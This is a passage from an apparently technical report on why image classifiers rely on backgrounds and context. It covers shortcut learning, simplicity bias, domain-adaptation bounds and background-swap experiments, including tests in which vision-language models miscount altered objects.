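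Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule lets a classifier multiply the odds from the two cues or, equivalently, add their logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid\text{outline, ground})}{P(\text{camel}\mid\text{outline, ground})}=\pm\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\pm\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\pm1.73\pm2.94$$

Each sign is plus if the cue points to a cow and minus if it points to a camel. A cow's outline on grass gives a total of 4.68, which corresponds to a 99% probability of a cow. A cow's outline on sand gives −1.21, so "camel" is the better guess, with a 77% probability.

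The outline never has enough weight to overrule the ground. The best possible classifier therefore gives every photograph the label that the ground suggests, and its accuracy depends entirely on where the animals stand:

| Backgrounds in use | Ground matches label | Best classifier from training | Outline alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Reversed | 5% | 5% | 85% |

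The confidence scores depend only on the two readings, so after this change they are still 99% when the cues agree and 77% when they conflict. With reversed backgrounds, the cues conflict in about four photographs out of five, and the classifier labels fewer than 1% of those correctly despite its 77% confidence.

Training that works correctly leads to this classifier. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax outputs equal the true probabilities, so empirical risk minimisation on these photographs favours exactly this classifier, and more photographs from the same source bring the network closer to it. Because training minimises an average, the 5% of photographs with mismatched ground have little effect, but the classifier gets every one of them wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Using the outline alone would raise worst-group accuracy to 85%, but ordinary training doesn't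 favour this because average accuracy would fall by ten points.

If the ground's reliability drops to 80%, its weight falls to 1.39, below the outline's 1.73, and the best classifier follows the outline whenever the two conflict. Its accuracy is then 85% in all three rows of the table. The ground now affects only the classifier's confidence, which is 96% when the cues agree and 59% when they conflict. The classifier switches from following the ground to following the outline when the ground's reliability falls below 85%, the reliability of the outline.

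Real photographs contain many more cues. If a second, independent cue from the animal, such as its coat texture, were also 85% reliable, it would bring the animal's total weight to 3.47, and the two cues together could outweigh the ground. But cues from one animal tend to fail together (a tree that hides the outline also hides the coat), so a second cue usually adds less weight than it would if it were independent.

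D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call failures of this sort structural. One of their examples is a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. The ink may have carried information from the doctor's examination that was missing from the picture of the lesion. If so, any classifier with the best possible test score would have had to use the ink, even though it would be absent if the classifier were used before a doctor examined the patient.

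### Simple features come first

In the cow and camel example the object cue is unreliable, but in many photographs the animal is in plain view and its shape is enough to identify it. An outline that always matched the label would have infinite weight in the sum above, so the best classifier would ignore the ground. If real networks still rely on the ground, the cause must be something about how they learn.

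One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple rules before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with the task of telling white swans from bears. Colour separates them with one threshold and fails only on polar bears, while shape could separate them almost perfectly but needs a more complicated rule. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to get the best accuracy possible from that feature. One piece is enough if one label always has positive values and the other negative values. A feature counts as more complex if one label has values in the middle and the other at both ends, because a single cut can't separate them.

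A network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple and one complex feature, provably ends up relying almost entirely on the simple one, even though both predict the label perfectly. The weight on the complex feature barely changes from its random starting value. The proof assumes many input dimensions, a particular random initialisation and a loss function called the hinge loss, and it covers only that artificial dataset.

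In one of their experiments, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or a truck in the other, with 0 always paired with car and 1 with truck. Four standard image networks learned to use the digit alone. Scrambling the vehicles left their accuracy essentially unchanged, while scrambling the digits reduced it to chance. This is less surprising than it looks, because the digits identified the label perfectly, while a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so even an ideal classifier did not need the vehicles.

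In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% reliable and added several complex features that were each 100% reliable. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, but networks trained with it relied on it exclusively and scored about 95%. The log-odds calculation would have given the complex features all the weight, so these networks did worse than the best classifier even on the training distribution. The result held when learning rates, batch sizes and two other settings were varied, though Shah and colleagues point out that other settings might avoid the problem.

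Simplicity bias also makes the confidence problem worse. The ideal classifier for cows and camels at least becomes less confident when the cues conflict, whereas a network that doesn't use the complex feature is just as confident when that feature contradicts the simple one.

Simplicity bias explains reliance on backgrounds only if backgrounds are simpler than objects, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. This is plausible for a plain green or blue background, but less obvious for a cluttered kitchen, which may be harder to recognise than the kettle in it. Their notion of a feature was also tied to datasets built for the purpose. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

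### How the shortcut crowds out the real rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed the whole course of training mathematically. In their model, an input is a long list of numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither number alone helps predict it. The third number is a shortcut that agrees with the label in most examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

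At first, the weights on the real rule and on the shortcut grow by a similar percentage at each step. But the shortcut predicts the label by itself, which gives its weights an extra push that is larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, or about 100 for 10,000 inputs. The network soon uses the shortcut to label almost every example. In the second phase, the weights on the real rule nearly stop growing, because the shortcut handles nearly all the examples and the loss function makes an example contribute almost nothing to the next update once the network gets it right by a wide margin.

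The theorem shows that as the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on those where it disagrees. This happens even when there are enough examples to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent.

The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations in which counterexamples kept a fixed, larger share, and there the network learned the real rule later in training. Some of its neurons came to respond to the rule and others to the shortcut, which the network never entirely dropped. In this model, then, reliance on the shortcut can be partial, whereas it was total in Shah and colleagues' experiments. The number of camels on grass in the training set therefore matters a great deal. The evidence for late learning is weaker than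 for the main theorem, since it consists of simulations and a proof for a single idealised neuron.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related theorem that, early in training, a network learns a frequent and strong context cue faster than the core cue. The theorem applies in the neural tangent kernel regime, an approximation in which the weights change so little that the network behaves much like a linear model.

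*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reaches a partly different conclusion. It treats parts of a network as competing strategies and examines which ones survive in the long run. Its theorems imply that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, whereas training on small random batches, which makes the updates noisier, favours core features. This need not contradict the earlier proofs, which describe training with little noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume very large batches, and Shah and colleagues' theorem uses batches proportional in size to the whole dataset. But most engineers already train on small batches, and Shah and colleagues varied the batch size in their experiments without eliminating the bias, so any long-run benefit of noise may come too slowly to help in practice.

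### Two skews in the data

Simplicity bias cannot be the whole explanation either. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, set out to find tasks so easy that neither of the usual explanations would apply, and then asked whether training would still go wrong. Their tasks satisfy five conditions:

- The core cue always determines the label.
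- The distribution of the core cue is the same in training and in use.
- Given the label, the background is independent of the core cue.
- The background takes only two values in training.
- The background enters the classifier as a separate input, so there is nothing to disentangle.

A straight boundary on the core cue is enough to classify the training examples, and the background is only partly reliable. In the simplest case, with one kind of cow, one kind of camel and two backgrounds, the classifier with the widest margin ignores the background. Nagarajan and colleagues give two reasons why classifiers trained on realistic data rely on it anyway.

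They call one of them geometric skew. Among linear classifiers that get every training example right, long training with the usual losses tends towards the one with the widest margin, which also needs the smallest weights to give every example a score of at least 1. Classifying more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger collection includes more difficult cases. Suppose 9,500 animals appear on their usual ground and 500 on the wrong one. Classifying all 10,000 by shape alone takes large weights. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by relying on the ground for most of the 9,500 and using small weights on shape to classify the 500 correctly.

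Write $r$ for the size of the shape weights needed for the mismatched minority alone, divided by the size needed for everything. With the background coded as +1 or −1, the weight $w$ on the background satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Swapping the background lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, so an animal that only just reached the required score of 1 is misclassified. If mismatched animals are nearly as common and as varied as the others, so that $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the swap has little effect on the score.

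Statistical skew comes from stopping. Early in training every example has about the same influence, so the first updates simply add up how often each cue agrees with the label. If the ground matches the label with frequency $p$, its weight gets a push in proportion to $2p-1$, which is 0.9 at 95% and zero at 50%. Later updates could remove this weight, but by then the examples fit well and the updates have become tiny. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's influence relative to the core cue is at most of the order of

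$$\frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{\ln t}$$

after training for a time $t$, with a lower bound that shrinks equally slowly. The numerator is the log-odds weight from the cow and camel example, 2.94 at 95%. The denominator is the discouraging part, since halving the ratio means squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

They tested this on neural networks by making two copies of each picture, one with a matching artificial background cue and one with a mismatched cue. They then duplicated the matching pictures until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry, so any extra reliance on the cue had to come from statistical skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue, both on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs.

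The two formulas apply to linear classifiers on tasks that meet all five conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that without the skews, these classifiers do not rely on the background, so the skews fully explain the reliance in this setting. For deep networks, they offer the geometric argument as an intuition. The geometric argument also depends on weights growing with the size of the dataset, which they measured but did not derive.

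Some of their examples don't fit the usual explanation, in which a cue goes with a label. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, accuracy fell by at least 20%. They traced the failure to a correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels, which nobody would notice by looking at the pictures or checking them for suspicious backgrounds.

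### Equal test scores, different classifiers

Suppose that every cow in the collection stands on grass, every camel on sand, and every animal is in plain view. Several rules would then pass a held-out test, as in the made-up task of stars and moons. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many classifiers with equally good test scores. Which one it returns may depend on arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights.

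If the training data reward reliance on the background (structural failure), every network trained on them should fail in much the same way when the context changes. If the data don't determine whether a network relies on the background (underspecification), networks that differ only in their random seeds should behave differently once the context changes.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test pictures the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures gave little indication of how well it would do on pixelated ones. Copies of a larger network, first trained on 300 million images,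 were much more accurate on damaged pictures, but the spread in their scores was still about twenty times as large on low-contrast pictures as on ordinary ones.

These numbers support underspecification, but they also suggest that its effect is limited. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, and nearly all of that loss was common to every copy. The loss varied by only a few points between seeds. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, the copies averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed explores only some of the classifiers that a procedure could return, so the true range may be wider. Still, these results suggest that the copies share a large weakness and that the seed changes its size only slightly.

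D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the second. As the network and the dataset grow, any two random first layers lead to the same error on the training distribution. Yet for either one, some small shift of the inputs can triple its error while hardly affecting the other's. The network predicts a number instead of a category, and an adversary who knows the random layer chooses the shift. The result therefore shows that such differences can exist, but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary change of scenery would expose them.

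Buyers should be aware that the result of testing a classifier under shift applies only to the particular network tested. If the vendor retrains it with the same code and data, the new network could have the same headline accuracy but behave differently on a new camera.

### A bound on accuracy after a shift

The arguments so far explain why a classifier comes to rely on context. A separate line of theory tries to limit how much that can cost. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result, for classifiers with two labels. Let $S$ be the source, meaning the training distribution, and $T$ the target, meaning the distribution in use. For every classifier $h$ in a class $H$, such as all the networks of a given design,

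$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The term on the left is the error rate in use, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on the training distribution, which a held-out test estimates.

The middle term measures how much the two distributions differ in ways that classifiers of this design can detect. Any two classifiers in the class disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so engineers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled pictures, in practice by training a classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures.

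The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. If it is large, no classifier in the class does well in both settings, and we cannot expect training on the source alone to produce one that does well on the target.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate is at most the rate at which they disagree on the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

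The bound can be computed for the cows and camels with reversed backgrounds. The outline rule and the ground rule disagree on 18.5% of photographs in training and 81.5% after the reversal. No other pair's disagreement changes more, so half the divergence is 0.815 − 0.185 = 0.63. The best joint classifier is the outline rule, with 15% error in both settings, so $\lambda$ is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. For the ground rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.98, and the true error after the reversal is 0.95. For the outline rule, the true error is 0.15, but the bound is 0.15 + 0.63 + 0.30 = 1.08, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

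The bound is nearly exact for the classifier that fails but too loose to be useful for the one that works. Only one of its three terms, the error on the training distribution, depends on which classifier the engineer picked. The other two describe the whole class of classifiers, including its worst members. Ranking classifiers by the bound is therefore the same as ranking them by their error on the training distribution, which in this case puts the classifier that fails ahead of the one that works.

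The bound is looser still for real networks. If a new camera stamps the date in the corner of every picture, a flexible network can detect the stamp, which pushes the middle term to its maximum of 1 even if the classifier in use ignores that corner. Estimating the divergence from samples also adds a term that grows with the VC dimension of the class. This dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled pictures from each distribution, the extra term is about 21, though an error bound of 1 already guarantees nothing. And $\lambda$ depends on target labels, which the engineer doesn't have.

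In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) took the existing bounds that seemed most usable and tested them on image classification tasks. All of them were vacuous, meaning they allowed an error rate of 100% or more, and much of the looseness came from terms for sample size. Combining the bounds with newer techniques that account for the particular network and data made them much tighter. Later work has done more to broaden the bounds than to tighten them. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) gives a bound that covers any kind of shift, but acknowledges that its margin can be much larger than the error a classifier actually makes.

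So failure is possible when the bound is large, but the bound does not predict it. The bound is more useful as a list of what has to go right: low error on the source, a target that looks similar to the source, and some classifier that works on both.

### Why no method can handle every shift

No training method can do without those conditions. In the collection where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the labels fit two different tasks equally well. One is to name the animal, and the other is to name the habitat, with "cow" meaning pasture and "camel" meaning desert. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two tasks. If the trained classifier is then given a picture of a cow on sand, either label is right for one task and wrong for the other. Over many such pictures, the error rates for the two tasks add up to 100%, so the classifier must have an error rate of at least 50% on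 one of them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, states that without an assumption relating the source and target distributions, a classifier can be perfect on everything from the source and arbitrarily bad on the target. Collecting data from several places helps only if the places differ in the right way. If grass goes with cows on every farm in the collection, nothing in the data indicates that this association is unstable.

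In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) consider three assumptions: source and target inputs look similar, some classifier in the class under consideration works well on both, and the right label for any given input stays the same (covariate shift). They prove that covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions are not enough to guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks labelled target examples.

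A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training pictures that most resemble the target pictures. For some pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training inputs, this reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and ruins it on the other. An engineer could not tell from those inputs whether it would help or hurt.

Learning can require a lot of data even under strong assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible photographs is enormous. They also find settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target pictures, which are usually easy to collect.

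A classifier might instead decline to answer when a picture is unfamiliar. But *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that no method for detecting unfamiliar pictures can have a guarantee that holds uniformly across a rich enough family of possible distributions.

These worst-case results rule out only a guarantee against every conceivable shift. Actual shifts are far from arbitrary, because gravity, optics and cow behavior stay the same from one farm to the next. A method that exploits such regularities can do well in practice without contradicting any theorem. A mismatch between training and use can even help. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that some classes of logical functions can be learned from a particular distribution that differs from the test distribution, but not from the test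 distribution itself. In the cow and camel example, deliberately training on pictures with randomly assigned backgrounds would make the outline rule the best available, and that rule would keep its 85% accuracy wherever the animals stood. Several remedies covered later in the report work similarly.

### Applying the theory to a deployed system

If most of the first-person clips used to train Facebook's classifier came from games, each of the mechanisms above could have led it to mistake the Christchurch video's viewpoint for that of a harmless game. The company could count its first-person training clips by source and use the counts to calculate a log-odds weight for the viewpoint. The share of real attacks among those clips would indicate how many counterexamples the network had to learn from. Such counts take little work and can identify a risky cue before anyone is harmed, but published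 accounts of the case do not include them.

Even with the counts, we would not know whether the network used the cue. The theorems about training cover linear models, networks with one hidden layer, or approximations that behave like linear models, usually with data generated from a formula and one context cue. A video classifier has many layers and can draw on thousands of overlapping cues, most of which nobody has named. None of the theorems is specifically about vision-language models.

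Theory also cannot predict the error rate in the next deployment, because that rate depends on a distribution nobody has sampled yet. Most of the models in this section also include only one shift at a time. In experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that combined shifts usually reduce accuracy more than single ones. But when one shift is much harder than the rest, adding the easier ones makes little further difference, an exception that no formula in this section would have predicted.

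The mechanisms are also hard to tell apart because they can produce identical mistakes. A network may rely on grass because the cows in its training images are often hidden, because green is easy to learn, because few of the images show cows on sand, or because of its random seed. The fixes differ. Clearer images of the animals would help if the cows were often hidden, while more images of cows on sand would help if those were scarce.

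## Experiments that change the background of a photograph

An experimenter can test whether a network relies on the grass in a photograph of a cow by keeping the cow and replacing the grass. Most experiments of this kind compare accuracy on several versions of a photograph, such as the original, the object on another background, the object on a blank background, and the background with the object erased.

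Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, used a simple form of the design. They cut the rectangle containing the object out of ImageNet photographs and had a program fill the hole with plausible scenery. Then they pasted the rectangle back at three sizes, either into the scene it came from or into a randomly chosen one. ResNet-50 gets 76.1% of the ordinary ImageNet test photographs right. With the object in the centre of the new pictures, it scored:

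| Share of the picture taken up by the object | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% |

Changing only the background lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points for the smallest objects and 19 for the largest. In ImageNet, the object takes up about half the picture on average and is usually near the centre, so the ordinary test seldom requires a network to recognise a small object against an unusual background.

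### Early experiments

In an early experiment, *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted an object, such as an elephant, into a photograph of a room and moved it from place to place. At some positions an object detector missed or mislabelled the pasted object. Sometimes its labels for other things in the room changed too, even for things some distance away.

A year later Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, which became a standard test for remedies. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on a background that matches their habitat. The test set includes every combination of bird type and background, so researchers can measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination a classifier handles worst. Waterbirds resembles the cow and camel example, except that the bird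 is usually in plain view and a network could in principle ignore the background.

Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested how much ImageNet classifiers rely on backgrounds, using ImageNet-9, a set of pictures with mixed foregrounds and backgrounds. Networks could often classify a picture from its background alone. More accurate networks relied on backgrounds less, according to Fatima and colleagues' summary.

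In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks rely more on shape or texture, using images such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard networks mostly answered "elephant". The networks were not relying on context here, since skin is part of the animal. But grass and water also have textures, so a network that mainly uses texture may have more trouble distinguishing an animal from its background.

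### Accuracy and distance in ImageNet-OOC1k

These experiments mostly sorted backgrounds into suitable and unsuitable ones, but Bersch and colleagues wanted a graded scale. To build their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, they erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps and checked each scene by eye. They also collected 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 categories. They pasted objects into 260 of the scenes to make 953,862 pictures, then tested 35 networks on them, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and a version of CLIP.

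The scale comes from the classifiers themselves. In a network's last layer, each category has its own list of feature weights, and if two categories have similar lists, the same features raise both scores. Write $u_i$ for the list belonging to category $i$. The distance between categories $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues computed these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. On the result, hens are close to other birds and holsters are close to weapons. The distance of a pasted object runs from the category of the object it replaced.

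All 35 networks became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points between the 25 nearest categories and the 25 farthest, with drops of about 9 to 19 points across networks. CLIP also became less accurate, even though it had learned from captions. Both groups consist of pasted pictures, so these drops don't include the accuracy lost to cutting and pasting itself.

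The scenes with nothing pasted into them suggest why distance matters. Six representative networks correctly named the category of the erased object in 13.3% of these scenes on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 categories. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories nearest to the right one, roughly nine times the share expected by chance. A scene that once held a hen therefore seems to raise the scores of birds in general, which would make a pasted duck easier to recognize and a pasted television harder.

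Using classifiers to define the distance and then testing classifiers with it looks circular, but this is not a serious problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points in the eight networks, out of 35, that had contributed to the scale, and by 13.3 points in the 21 networks from unrelated families. A new scale built from three networks that had no part in the first one gave an average fall of 12.0 points.

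The choice of distance measure matters more. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the same pictures by how far apart the categories are in WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary, accuracy fell and then rose again. Two measures of how alike the categories look in photographs gave the same U shape. Accuracy declined steadily only with the kind of distance that describes how categories compete inside a classifier, so this result does not show that accuracy falls steadily as a scene becomes stranger to a person.

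The average trend does not hold for every scene. Accuracy tended to fall with distance in 184 of the 260 backgrounds, but it tended to rise in the other 76, strongly so in 25. Most of the decline came from natural scenes, while the backgrounds where accuracy rose were more often rooms, roads and other human settings. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that this is because a kitchen can plausibly contain many kinds of object and a stretch of open sea only a few. Someone choosing where to install a camera may find the variation between backgrounds more useful than the average.

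### Objects that a network registers and then loses

Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one of the networks, a vision transformer named ViT-B/16, to find where it lost the object's label. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, 196 in this case, and processes them together over many layers. An extra element, the class token, gathers information from the patches and determines the final label. Researchers can apply the network's last layer to a single patch to see which label that patch would get by itself.

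In some of the wrongly labelled pictures, many patches still pointed to the right object. The patches and the class token both moved towards the object's category up to the second-to-last layer. In the last layer, the patches continued in that direction but the class token turned away. The right label had a median rank of second in these cases and was among the network's top five in 98.7% of them.

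A simple rule corrected some of these errors by switching to the runner-up when the top two scores were close, the two categories were not near neighbours, and the patches supporting the runner-up formed a compact cluster. On 75,000 pictures, the rule recovered 4,277 of the lost objects but made 456 correct answers wrong, and overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Bersch and colleagues chose the rule's settings using the same pictures, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The unchanged rule also helped in four other transformers. One of these averages its patches instead of using a class token, so the class token cannot be the only cause of the errors.

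Losing an object at the last step explains only some of the errors. As distance grew, most of the additional errors were pictures in which few patches indicated the object at all. The analysis also does not establish why the class token shifts away from the object.

### Object detectors that stay silent

An object detector has to find an object before it can label it, and a strange background can stop it from finding the object at all. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. For 1,079 photographs containing a single object, they replaced the background with a real scene in which a detector had found no objects.

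The detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs, depending on the detector. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%, so the detectors reported fewer objects overall, both real and false. This kind of failure is easy to overlook in use because a guard watching the screen just sees fewer detections.

Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. A detector first proposes candidate boxes and then scores them, so a lower threshold cannot recover an object that has no candidate box. In the scenes that suited the object least, the share of objects with any candidate box around them fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%.

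Zlotnikov and colleagues also measured how well each object suited its scene, by counting how often the two occur together. For an object $o$ and a type of place $p$, their measure is

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p)=\frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

The score for an object and a kind of place is 0 if they occur together exactly as often as expected by chance. It approaches 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with the inside of a pub and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

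Detectors did best in scenes in the middle of the suitability scale, rather than in the most suitable ones. They lost 22.5% of candidate boxes at the unsuitable end, 3.6% in the middle and 9.9% at the suitable end. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a detector learns specific details of familiar pairings, such as where an oven stands in a kitchen and how large it looks, and that a pasted oven doesn't match them. This explanation is plausible but untested. In ImageNet-OOC1k, by contrast, performance was best with the nearest categories and declined steadily with distance. The two studies differ in task and in how they measure fit, and evidently no single quantity captures how far an object is out of context.

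These detectors also miss more objects when the background stays the same but the object changes. Rotating an object in place raised misses by 94% on average, and shrinking it raised them by 106%. Both changes alter the object's relation to the scene, but they also alter its appearance, which may well have the larger effect.

### CLIP on new backgrounds

*Concept Regions Matter*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, suggests that when a new background leads CLIP to a wrong label, the network often was not focusing on the background. The study took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches and railway tracks to kitchens. A standard version of CLIP labeled 52.2% of the resulting 33,000 pictures correctly, an average of 23.8 points less than on the original photographs. Accuracy barely fell in a few categories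 but dropped by more than 50 points in others.

To find out which part of a picture produced a wrong label, Agarwal and colleagues grouped patches with similar content. They then blocked the network from using one group at a time and measured how much the match between picture and label weakened. If the groups that mattered lay mainly outside the object, they attributed the error to the background. By this measure, the background accounted for 15.6% of the errors, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A larger share, 43.7%, were confusions between similar-looking categories, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang (a kind of gibbon), with the network focused on the animal.

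These numbers are hard to reconcile if "driven by the background" means "caused by the change of background". CLIP mislabelled 47.8% of the new pictures, and the method classed 15.6% of those errors as driven by the background, which is about 7.5% of all the new pictures. But accuracy had fallen by 23.8 percentage points. New errors equal to at least 16 points must therefore be cases where the decisive patches lay on the object or the method found no clear answer. The new scenery may have changed the outcome of a close decision between two apes without being the main evidence for either, or the editing model may have altered the animal slightly when it redrew the picture. In either case, a heatmap centred on the object does not show that the background was harmless.

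When Agarwal and colleagues also shrank the object, the share of background-driven errors more than doubled, to 33.9%. This agrees with the results for small objects in ResNet-50. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 versions of CLIP and related models in all. Larger models were usually more accurate on new backgrounds, up to 65.2%, but the background caused about as large a share of their errors as in smaller ones.

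### The right outline with the wrong label

Segmentation programs label every pixel, so they can show directly whether a network has located an object but given it the wrong label. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) adapted Waterbirds to test this in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*. They trained one set of networks on equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. The training images for a second set showed 1,167 birds of each type against the matching background and 62 against the other. They tested both sets on equal numbers of every combination.

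With balanced training, a network based on ResNet-50 labelled 5.7% of the bird pixels as the wrong type of bird and 2.6% as background. With unbalanced training, these figures rose to 12.6% and 4.0%. Most of the added error came from confusing the two types of bird, while the outlines remained largely correct. In some pictures, the network labelled one part of a bird as a land bird and another part as a water bird.

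Achara and colleagues repeated the experiment with unaltered COCO photographs, using training sets in which most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. The networks tended to mislabel animals that broke this pattern. For example, they would outline an indoor dog well but call it a cat. Both experiments used only two easily confused categories and two kinds of setting, so they show that this failure exists but not how common it is in a program with hundreds of categories.

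### Familiar things with an extra leg

Researchers have mostly tested vision-language models in the opposite way, by keeping the scene and nearly all of the object and changing one part whose usual number is well known. The changed part is then the core cue, and the rest of the picture is context that points to the usual answer.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and grids of dots or tally marks. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across the seven tasks and 2.12% on the animals' legs. About three quarters of all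 their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

Random miscounts would not cluster on the usual number, so poor counting does not explain these errors. The models' image-processing stage does not explain them either. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of that stage, and it got the legs right 95.26% of the time. The information was present at that point but did not reach the answer, much like the objects that ViT-B/16 registered and then lost. Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21 points to 38.14%, so the scenery accounts for a good part of the error, though the altered subject was still recognisable.

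Newer models still have the problem, but how often they fail depends heavily on the subject of the image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 15.1% of altered pictures and gave the usual number in 84.5%, but it was right on 85.1% of altered industrial images.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful of these tests, using 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in a count, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. They kept most counts small so that counting would be easy. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, while Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model, got 64.6% right.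 The models were wrong far more often when a part had been removed than when one had been added.

Telling the models that some images had been altered, and that they should count only what they saw, raised accuracy slightly, by 4.3 points. So did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the sight of the parrot, not the word, triggers the habit.

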